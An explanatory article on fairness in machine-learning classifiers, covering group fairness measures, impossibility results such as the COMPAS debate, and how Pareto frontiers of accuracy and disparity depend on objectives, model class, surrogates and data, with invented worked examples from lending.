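# Pareto efficiency as a goal for fair machine learning: the accuracy-fairness frontier and the search for a general definition

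## What do accuracy, group fairness and Pareto efficiency mean?

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people, such as men and women or racial groups, and how to make that treatment more equal. Lenders, employers and courts use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. Making a model treat groups more equally often makes its predictions less accurate, so developers need a way to tell whether the loss of accuracy is necessary. They can use Pareto efficiency, a concept from economics. A model is Pareto efficient in accuracy and fairness when no available alternative improves one without worsening the other.

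### Predicting who will repay

A bank deciding on loan applications knows some features of each applicant, such as income and credit history, and wants to predict whether the applicant would repay (1) or default (0). A binary classifier is a rule that turns the features into a yes-or-no prediction. Usually, a model first predicts the probability of repayment, say 0.7, and the bank then approves every applicant whose probability is above a threshold.

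The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the probabilities are correct, a threshold of one half produces the fewest mistakes, as the textbook chapter *Classification* shows. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan should set the threshold higher. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the example of a lender that loses about four and a half times as much by approving a defaulter as by refusing someone who would have repaid, which makes its best threshold 0.82.

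Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 300 past applicants from two groups and knows how each loan turned out. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 108 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 32 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 48 | 48 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of applicants the classifier gets wrong, by refusing a repayer or approving a defaulter. It gets 66 of 300 wrong, an error rate of 0.22. Accuracy is the share it gets right, 0.78. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay, which is 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

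"Positive" means repayment throughout this example. Some authors instead treat default as the positive outcome, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) does in its loan illustration. A false negative is then a defaulter whom the lender failed to spot.

### Four measures of group fairness

Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval) and G is the group. Each of the four measures below requires some rate to be equal across groups. The disparity is the difference between the groups' rates, which is zero when the requirement is met.

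Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank approved 140 of 200 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B, so the approval rates are 0.70 and 0.42 and the disparity is 0.28. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also measures disparity as the absolute difference between the two rates, which must stay below some tolerance. It lists a second version in which the ratio of the two rates must be at least 0.8, and the ratio here is 0.60, which is below that threshold.

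Demographic parity is practical because it can be checked without knowing who would really have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as a reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt and his co-authors objected that a bank could satisfy the measure while selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also objected that a perfect classifier, one that approved exactly the people who would repay, would violate it whenever base rates differ between the groups.

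Their own proposal, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would repay and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The bank approved 108 of 120 repayers in group A (0.90) and 30 of 40 in group B (0.75), a disparity of 0.15.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, is stricter. It keeps that condition and adds a matching one for defaulters, so that false positive rates must be equal too:

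P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates are 32 out of 80 (0.40) and 12 out of 60 (0.20). There are now two gaps, 0.15 and 0.20, and we need a rule to combine them into a single disparity. Taking the larger gives 0.20, while taking the average would give 0.175.

A perfect classifier satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, which was much of their appeal to Hardt and his co-authors. But both measures depend on the recorded outcome. *Classification* reports the worry that recorded outcomes often reflect existing injustice, in which case equal rates measured against them accomplish little.

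The last of the four is equal error rates, which Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, discuss under the name disparate mistreatment:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B)

The classifier makes 44 mistakes among 200 people in group A and 22 among 100 in group B. Both error rates are 0.22, so the disparity is zero.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Disparity |
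|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds (larger gap) | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.75 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal error rates | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

So the same decisions are perfectly fair on one measure and far from fair on another. Even though the last row shows zero, the bank turns away one in four creditworthy people in group B and only one in ten in group A, a difference an applicant would care about. The totals match because the bank also approves a larger share of group A's defaulters.

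### Why no single measure has won

The bank can rarely bring every disparity to zero if base rates differ. The share of a group that it approves is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the bank achieved equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.40 in both groups, it would approve 70% of group A and 60% of group B, which violates demographic parity. Under equalized odds, the approval rates match only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its predictions are useless for telling them apart. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

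A related conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups: among people marked high risk, similar shares went on to reoffend. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. With reoffending as the positive outcome and FNR for the false negative rate, the quantities obey an identity:

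FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. No adjustment to the score could remove that gap while keeping the other two measures equal.

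Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. Their first condition was calibration within each group, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive. The other two were that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If negatives average x and positives average y in both groups, then (1 − p)x + py = p for each group. When the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only when base rates are equal.

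These theorems concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues extended theirs to approximate equality, but the extension takes effect as the tolerance approaches zero and gives no specific bound for a tolerance of several percentage points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which allowing small disparities left many models that were approximately fair on measures that conflict in theory.

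The choice of measure still matters. In the credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues calculated that their lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the groups' data differ, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list will violate some other criterion, however long the list. They trace the disagreement over measures to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s, and no measure has won general acceptance since. A concept that works with whichever measure a developer picks is therefore useful.

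### Dominance and the frontier

A developer can try to reduce a disparity at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a fairness requirement to the quantity that the algorithm optimises. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

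Each method produces another classifier at each setting. The bank might end up with six candidates, including P, the one already tested, and U, which approves everyone. Disparity here means the gap in approval rates.

| Classifier | Error rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| T | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| U | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Q makes fewer mistakes than R and has a smaller disparity, so anyone who cares only about these two columns has no reason to use R. They have no reason to use T either, because S has the same error rate and a smaller disparity. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, if f₁, …, fₘ are quantities to minimise, model w dominates model v when fᵢ(w) ≤ fᵢ(v) for every i and fᵢ(w) < fᵢ(v) for at least one i. A model is Pareto efficient when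 no model in the set under consideration dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient models, which here are P, Q, S and U.

Pareto efficiency is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who used the idea in his work on economic efficiency and the distribution of income. In economics, an allocation of goods is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Pareto called such allocations "optimal", which is a little misleading because many very different allocations can qualify. Engineers later applied the idea to design problems with competing goals, such as cost and strength. In fair machine learning, the competing goals are usually error and disparity.

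Pareto efficiency only rules out dominated options. Kamani and colleagues note that points on the frontier cannot dominate one another, so a decision-maker has to choose among them according to how much each objective matters. Moving from P to Q adds two mistakes per hundred applicants and narrows the approval gap by 13 percentage points. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a mistake does, who bears it, and why the gap matters. An efficient model can be morally objectionable, or useless like U, which involves no prediction but stays on the frontier because no other candidate has a disparity of zero.

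Whether a classifier is efficient also depends on which alternatives are considered. If the bank's developers found a classifier with an error rate of 0.21 and a disparity of 0.12, it would dominate both P and Q, and neither would remain on the frontier. Anyone claiming that a classifier is efficient therefore needs to state the model class, such as all linear classifiers or all possible decision rules.

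Pareto efficiency also depends on the stated objectives, and researchers have drawn frontiers with several different sets of them. The choice can change which candidates are on the frontier. If the bank measured disparity by the gap in error rates between groups instead of the gap in approval rates, P would have zero disparity and the lowest error rate of the six candidates. It would then dominate the other five, and the frontier would shrink to P alone.

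## Which trade-off does the frontier describe?

Two researchers who each call a classifier "Pareto efficient" may be making different claims if they compared it on different quantities, against different alternatives or with different data. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of fair classifiers interpret Pareto optimality in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change which models count as efficient.

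### Three models and three frontiers

The following example uses invented numbers for three models tested on two groups of equal size. Disparity here means the gap between the groups' error rates.

| Model | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Overall error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| B | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0 points |
| C | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 25 points |

Let e₁ and e₂ be the two groups' error rates and p₁ and p₂ their shares of the population, so that the overall error is e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂. Let Δ be the disparity on whichever fairness measure the developer has chosen. A frontier always consists of the models that no other model dominates, but researchers minimise different lists of quantities:

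- accuracy-disparity frontier: e and Δ
- group-error frontier: e₁ and e₂
- combined frontier: e₁, e₂ and |e₁ − e₂|

On overall error and disparity, A dominates C, with an error of 15% against 17.5% and a disparity of 10 points against 25. B has a higher overall error than either A or C but a smaller disparity, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. The accuracy-disparity frontier therefore consists of A and B. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, use this kind of frontier, as does *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026).

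Anyone who adopts it treats a smaller gap as good in itself, since B stays on the frontier even though both groups fare worse under B than under A. They also count every mistake equally, regardless of group, which gives larger groups more influence. If group 2 made up 60% of the population, C's overall error would be 15% and A's would be 16%. C would then join the frontier, even though each model's error rate for each group would be the same as before.

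On group errors alone, A dominates B because its error rates, 10% and 20%, are both below B's 22%. A and B are both better than C for group 1 and worse for group 2, so neither dominates C. The group-error frontier is therefore A and C. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, describe models on this frontier as doing "no unnecessary harm", meaning that nobody could reduce one group's error without raising another's. They add that discussions of optimality in the fairness literature usually concern the trade-off between error and unfairness instead. The group-error frontier rests on the value judgement that only each group's own treatment matters, not the gap between groups. C is therefore on the frontier even though its error rate is six times as high for group 1 as for group 2.

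The combined frontier comes from economics. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, treat the gap between the groups' errors as a third objective alongside each group's error. A no longer dominates B, because B has the smaller gap. C does better than both A and B for one group and worse for the other, so all three models are on the frontier.

Liang and colleagues chose this definition to cover people with very different values. A utilitarian, who wants the lowest overall error, would pick A, and so would a Rawlsian, who wants the lowest error for the worse-off group. An egalitarian, who wants the smallest gap, would pick B. C would suit someone who considers a mistake in group 2 more than a third worse than a mistake in group 1, perhaps because people in group 2 have more to lose. Liang and colleagues take no position on which of these preferences is right. As evidence that some people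 hold the egalitarian one, they cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less.

The drawback of this breadth is that the combined frontier rules out few models. If one model dominates another on the combined list, it must have a lower error for at least one group, because the gap cannot change while both errors stay the same. It therefore also dominates the other model on group errors, and on overall error and disparity. So every model on either of the other two frontiers is also on the combined one. The combined frontier can also include models that are on neither. For example, A would dominate a model with error rates of 20% and 26% on group errors, and B would dominate it on overall error and disparity, but none of the three models would dominate it on the combined list. Liang and colleagues show that the difference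 in size between the combined frontier and the group-error frontier depends on the information available to the model.

This relationship holds only if all the frontiers use the same error-rate gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) allows a different fairness measure, such as the gap in approval rates. Two models could then have the same group errors and different approval gaps. Both might be efficient in group errors, but only the one with the smaller approval gap could be on the combined frontier.

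In the example, C is only on the group-error frontier and B is only on the accuracy-disparity frontier, so the accuracy-disparity version is not the more general formulation, although *FairPOT* calls it that. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) uses a third pair of axes, overall error and the error of the worst-off group, on which A dominates both B and C.

A similar disagreement to the one over B arises with real data. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regression models on three samples of US employment data, adding a penalty for unfairness and varying its strength. When they plotted men's average loss against women's, the penalised models lay well away from the group-error frontier in all three samples. They concluded that the models were inefficient, which is correct for group losses. But each model was trained to minimise the overall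 loss plus a multiple of the unfairness penalty. If another model were better on one and no worse on the other, it would have a smaller total. So if training found the true minimum, the same models are efficient in overall loss and measured unfairness.

### Efficient among which models?

B could easily lose its place on the frontier. Suppose the developer reverses model A's decisions for a random one in eight members of group 1. That group's error rate rises to 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 90% = 20%. The resulting model, D, has a 20% error rate in both groups and dominates B on all three lists.

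Martinez and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a developer takes the efficient classifier that gives the worst-off group the lowest error, then worsens the predictions for every other group until all the groups' errors match, the result is at least as good for every group as any other classifier in the class with equal errors. D is unappealing because some of its errors are deliberate. It also requires the developer to know each person's group when making the decision. Where law or policy forbids that, D is unavailable and B may still be efficient.

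The narrowest comparison includes only models that have already been trained. Liu, Shen and their co-authors construct the frontier in *FairPOT* this way, by removing the dominated points from their results. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) likewise judges efficiency among the settings it tested. This comparison is easy to make and useful for choosing among existing models, but further training could produce a model that dominates them all.

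A model-specific frontier is broader, although researchers disagree about how much. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) uses the term for everything that a given architecture can achieve. If the architecture is ResNet-50, a neural network for recognising images, this includes every way of making a ResNet-50 fairer. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) used the term more narrowly, for what post-processing could do with one trained classifier. For each group, post-processing could mix the classifier's decisions with the opposite decisions, or with approving everyone or no one.

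Chai and colleagues showed that this narrower frontier can be too pessimistic. Under a standard assumption about how true and false positive rates change with the threshold, adjusting the threshold as well as mixing decisions gives higher accuracy at the same disparity. Some fairness methods therefore produce models beyond the published frontier, so it is not the limit for that architecture. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) raises the opposite problem, that perhaps no model in the class can reach the frontier. These criticisms can both be right. For example, an ordinary logistic regression cannot reverse decisions at random, so a frontier that relies on random reversals may include points the model cannot reach and miss better ones that retraining would find.

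A model-agnostic frontier is not restricted to one architecture. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* defines its frontier over all measurable functions, which in practice means every possible rule. Kim and colleagues also use the term "model-agnostic", but they optimise over tables of outcomes instead of rules. Their tables count correct and incorrect decisions in each group, like the bank's table in the previous section, and must match the true number of positives and negatives. A table with no mistakes meets this requirement, even if nobody could predict perfectly from the available features.

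Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading this frontier relative to the Bayes error, the lowest error that any rule could achieve with those features. They estimate this error at around 12% for Adult, a census dataset often used to test predictions of income. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* found the model-agnostic frontier uninformative on the same dataset because real models could not reach it.

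Even a frontier over all possible rules depends on the inputs. A bank that obtains better credit histories may be able to reduce both its errors and its disparity. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) writes the combined frontier as F(H) to show that it also depends on the model class H.

The choice of class has legal consequences. Liu, Molinari and Velez explain that under US employment law, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, argue that a frontier over a restricted class cannot settle whether such an alternative exists. Such a frontier cannot rule one out, because a better rule may lie outside the class, but it can prove that one exists if the class contains an available model with equal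 accuracy and less disparity than the employer's procedure.

### Real error and disparity, or substitutes?

The axes of a frontier may not show the quantities that a developer cares about. The error rate stays constant while a model's parameters change slightly, then jumps when a decision flips. Most training algorithms follow a slope downhill, so they minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead. This is often the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is −ln q when the model gave probability q to the actual outcome. If someone repays a loan, predicted repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally correct at a threshold of one half, but their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

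Disparity has the same problem. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two formulas for demographic parity. Let d be a person's score, with approval when d is above zero, and let φ be a smooth function:

real disparity = (share of group 1 with d > 0) − (share of group 2 with d > 0)

surrogate disparity = (average φ(d) in group 1) − (average φ(d) in group 2)

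In both cases a developer tries to bring the absolute value close to zero. A common choice is φ(d) = d, which compares average scores. In an invented example, each group has four applicants, of whom the first two would repay and the last two would default.

| Model | Group 1 scores | Group 2 scores | Average scores | Approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 |
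| N | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −3, −3 | 1 and −1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

M has a surrogate disparity of zero and N has one of 2, so N cannot dominate M on any frontier that uses this surrogate. But M approves three people in group 1 and only one in group 2, and it makes two mistakes. N makes no mistakes and approves the same number in each group, so it dominates M on actual error and disparity.

M looks fair because one very low score in group 1 and one high score in group 2 bring the averages together. Yao and colleagues found that such extreme scores are common enough to matter. With the average-score surrogate, they classed 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS as unusually far from the decision boundary, but under 1% in a bank marketing dataset. Functions that squeeze every score between 0 and 1 limit the mismatch. In their experiments, a steep S-shaped function of this kind gave fairer results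 than surrogates with no upper limit.

Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) had already shown in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many of the usual surrogate constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair". *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) maps the real disparity of linear classifiers on a small artificial dataset alongside the values that two common surrogates give, and the maps do not match.

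Surrogates do not always mislead, though. *Minimax Group Fairness* reports an experiment that trained models on log loss, using a Portuguese bank's marketing data. The trade-off curve had a similar shape whether its axes showed log loss or classification error. A developer can check this by calculating the real error and disparity of each trained model.

The choice between two reasonable measures of accuracy can also change which settings are efficient. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* describes tests on a dataset for predicting survival times. Six settings were efficient when accuracy meant how well a model ranked people by risk, but only one was when it meant how close the predicted survival probabilities were to actual outcomes.

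Finally, error and disparity may be measured on the training data or on separate test data. Suppose one model has an error of 10% and a disparity of 4 points on the training data, and another has 12% and 6 points, so the first dominates. If the first has partly memorised its training examples, it might have 16% and 9 points on the test data, while the second has 13% and 7 points and now dominates. Chai and colleagues distinguish the problem that an algorithm solves, which uses average losses on the training data, from the trade-off of interest, which uses error and disparity on the test data.

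Wei and Niethammer's frontier involves all of these choices. They fix a neural network architecture, measure accuracy by cross-entropy and train the candidates on training data. They then plot the candidates on test data and discard those that are dominated there. The result is an estimate of one architecture's frontier, subject to sampling error and limited to the candidates they trained.

### What a claim of efficiency should specify

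- The objectives: overall error or each group's error, and which fairness measure, if any.
- The model class: which features and architectures are allowed, and whether a model may use group membership or make random decisions.
- The measurements: real error rates and disparities, or surrogate losses.
- The data: the training sample, a test sample or the whole population.

For example, a bank could say that it compared 40 logistic regression models that use income and credit history but not group membership. It could add that, on its test data, every model with a lower error rate than the one it chose had a larger gap in approval rates, and every model with a smaller gap had a higher error rate.

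## Why did early work on fair classifiers aim for Pareto efficiency?

Around 2010, researchers began building classifiers with smaller disparities, usually losing some accuracy. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer modified naive Bayes, a simple way of estimating probabilities. Faisal Kamiran and Calders changed the training data instead. One of their methods trains an ordinary classifier and finds people close to its decision boundary. It then changes enough of their recorded outcomes to remove the disparity, and trains again on the altered data. Kamiran and Calders chose borderline cases to keep the loss of accuracy small. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) later tested this method.

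Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, wrote that these and similar methods lost significant accuracy. In their artificial example, which is extreme, ordinary classifiers were right 87% of the time but gave a favourable decision to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. A classifier that favoured both groups at equal rates was right 57% of the time, on data where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The loss was smaller on real data. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on three of their four datasets, most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

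### The case against dominated models

Nobody could say how much accuracy a given reduction in disparity was worth. Pareto efficiency was attractive because researchers could use it to compare methods without settling that question. Suppose someone judges models by

cost = error + λ × disparity

where λ is zero or more and expresses how much they care about disparity. Among the bank's candidates in the first section, Q had an error of 0.24 and a disparity of 0.15, while R had 0.25 and 0.20. Q's cost is lower by 0.01 + 0.05λ, which is positive for every λ. A lender with a λ of 0.1 and a regulator with a λ of 10 might choose very different models, but neither would choose R.

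US employment law gave another reason. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) cited the law's "business necessity" clause, which lets an employer justify some disparity by its performance needs, but only the least disparity that meets those needs. A dominated model may have more disparity than that.

### Lowest error within a limit on disparity

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar and his co-authors wanted to control the ratio between two groups' approval rates. Because such rates jump when a decision flips, they replaced the ratio with a covariance:

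cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the protected group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. If the protected group makes up a share s of the population, the covariance equals s(1 − s) times the difference between the groups' average distances. The covariance is therefore the average-score surrogate from the previous section, multiplied by a constant.

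They used it in two ways. If L(θ) is the training loss of a model with parameters θ, and θ* gives the lowest loss with no fairness requirement, a developer can solve either of these problems:

- maximum accuracy: minimise L(θ) subject to |cov| ≤ c
- maximum fairness: minimise |cov| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)L(θ*)

The maximum-fairness version was meant to address the business necessity clause. With γ = 0.05, the developer accepts a training loss up to 5% above the minimum and minimizes the covariance within that limit.

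A variant sets a separate loss limit for each person. The researchers tested both versions on a bank's marketing data, predicting which clients would take out a term deposit. The groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The maximum-accuracy version narrowed the gap only by moving younger and older clients from "will subscribe" to "will not". With individual limits, the researchers could prevent those moves, but accuracy was then lower at the same ratio.

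For classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines, the loss and the absolute covariance are both convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. Zafar and colleagues therefore stated that the trade-off between loss and covariance was Pareto optimal. They did not extend the claim to accuracy and approval rates, and they acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and the approval ratio only in experiments. The method could handle several groups at once, and they tried it with race and gender together.

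Michele Donini and co-authors took a similar approach in 2018 with fair empirical risk minimisation (FERM). They minimised the average loss while limiting how much the loss could differ between groups. For equal opportunity, for example, the limit applies to the difference between groups in the average loss among repayers. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a more general version that covers several fairness measures and can handle numerical outcomes, such as income, by dividing them into ranges. Its statistical bounds imply that with enough data the chosen model's loss and unfairness approach those of the best model within the limit. To make the problem easier to solve, Donini and his co-authors replaced the limit with a linear approximation. They developed this approach for kernel methods, a family of models that includes SVMs, and tested it with linear and non-linear SVMs.

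Agarwal and colleagues came closest to a general guarantee for real error rates and disparities. They looked for the classifier with the lowest error within a list of limits, such as "group A's approval rate may exceed the overall rate by at most two percentage points". They allowed randomised classifiers, which pick one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each applicant. An even mixture of two classifiers with error rates of 0.20 and 0.30 has an expected error rate of 0.25, and approval rates average in the same way. This averaging makes the problem convex, even though each ordinary classifier's error rate changes in jumps.

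They then treated the problem as a game between two players, with the payoff

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × (amount by which Q exceeds limit k)

One player chooses the randomised classifier Q to make this total small, while the other chooses the penalties λₖ to make it large. In each round, the algorithm raises the penalties on limits that the classifiers have been exceeding, then trains a new classifier with those penalties included in the loss for each decision.

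Suppose the groups are equally large and the penalty on group A's excess approvals is 0.1. Approving someone then adds 0.1 more to the loss than before in group A, and 0.1 less in group B. If the classifier may use group membership, its best thresholds move from 0.50 to 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B. The final randomised classifier weights the classifiers from all the rounds equally.

The accuracy of the result depends on ν, which sets how close to equilibrium the game must get, and B, which caps the total penalty. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the result's error is at most 2ν above that of the best randomised classifier within the limits, and that it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.005 and B = 100, both figures are about one percentage point. These bounds exclude sampling error, which is larger for small groups. The theorem's upper bound for these settings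 is about ten billion rounds, but the algorithm can stop sooner if it detects that it has reached the required precision.

The proof also assumes that each round finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a surrogate loss, so the guarantee does not strictly cover those results. Their method still matched or dominated the alternatives on test data, within statistical uncertainty. Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method often produced dominated models. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method removed the disparity but sometimes made more mistakes than necessary. Comparing the methods on a frontier therefore showed that some lost more accuracy than fairness required.

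### Better outcomes for every group

In a 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues took the economist's idea of making people better off more literally. They argued that equal approval rates can leave every group with fewer approvals than it could have had. They proposed "preferred impact", which requires only that each group receive at least as many approvals as it would under a classifier with equal rates. In the artificial example above, a preferred-impact classifier was right 76% of the time instead of 57%, and both groups received more approvals.

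They described its group benefits as Pareto-dominating those of the equal-rates classifier, but a third classifier could still dominate both. A frontier based only on approval rates would also be of little use, because a bank could give every group the highest possible rate by approving everyone. The proposal avoids this by maximising accuracy subject to minimum approval rates. The paper mentions Pareto optimality itself only at the end, in a suggestion for future work.

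*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models hiring over many generations of workers from two groups with the same distribution of ability. A group's reputation depends on the share of its members who do well at work. Workers decide how much to invest in education, which costs less for members of a group with a good reputation. Members of a group with a poor reputation invest less, so fewer of them do well and the group's reputation stays poor. Hiring the best-educated applicants regardless of group does not break this cycle.

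Hu and Chen's remedy is to make firms hire for temporary skilled jobs in proportion to each group's share of the population. Firms may then hire for permanent jobs however they like, and they choose workers based on past performance. The groups' reputations gradually converge, after which firms would hire in proportion even without the rule. Hu and Chen proved that the resulting equilibrium Pareto-dominates the equilibria under group-blind hiring and under hiring that relies on beliefs about each group. More members of the disadvantaged group get skilled jobs, and the other group does no worse. The theorem requires unsaturated demand for skilled workers, so that wages stay at their maximum. Its objectives are the two groups' employment outcomes, rather than a classifier's accuracy and disparity.

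### Was efficiency "an indisputable goal"?

By 2019 the idea had reached general readers through *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth that includes a chapter called "From Parity to Pareto". Their *Ethical Algorithm Design* summarises the programme as expressing values such as privacy and fairness formally and building them into algorithms. *Tradeoff Between Accuracy and Fairness*, a page of CSE 163 course notes based on the book, explains that even a perfectly accurate model can violate exact parity, which makes parity an awkward requirement. Kearns and Roth preferred to treat unfairness as a quantity to trade against error. Developers can then discard the dominated models, and people can debate which of the rest to use.

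Two years later, Kamani and colleagues wrote that a Pareto-efficient point had been "an indisputable goal" of this work from the outset. They thought it had lacked "a unified framework" for defining and achieving efficiency. They cited three papers for the goal: Zafar and colleagues on preferred impact, Hu and Chen on the labour market, and *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019), which aimed for efficiency in the accuracy of each group.

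None of the three set out to find the accuracy-disparity frontier, which was the goal of Kamani and his co-authors. Only Balashankar and colleagues made efficiency their central aim, and they compared groups with one another. Elsewhere in their paper, Kamani and colleagues cite *Fairness Constraints* and Kearns and Roth's book, which are better evidence because both concern accuracy and unfairness. But "indisputable" is still too strong, because Zafar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that parity may be the eventual goal in some settings. The record supports the weaker claim that several research groups found efficiency attractive and meant different things by it.

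### What was missing by 2020?

The complaint about a missing framework covers three things that may have been missing: a shared definition, an algorithm guaranteed to reach the frontier, and coverage of many fairness measures and groups.

Researchers lacked a shared definition because they had not agreed on which objectives to include. The mathematical definition of dominance was decades old and works for any list of objectives. In 2020, Wei and Niethammer applied it to the error and unfairness of neural networks, and showed that many existing methods were already minimising a weighted sum of the two. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro used the errors of separate groups that same year. Balashankar and his co-authors had already used the name "Pareto-efficient fairness" for an idea of their own.

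Algorithms for finding efficient classifiers already existed for some kinds of model. In 2015, Zafar and colleagues had one for logistic regression with a covariance limit, although it worked only with surrogates for error and disparity. For real errors and disparities, Agarwal and colleagues could get randomised classifiers within a stated distance of the frontier, provided that each round of training was exact. In 2018, Menon and Williamson derived the form of the best classifier given unlimited data. None of these results covered ordinary training of a neural network, whose loss is not convex, so an algorithm was still missing there. Kamani and colleagues did not supply it, because for such models they guarantee only a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the objectives' slopes is zero. Every efficient point meets this condition, but an inefficient point may meet it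 too.

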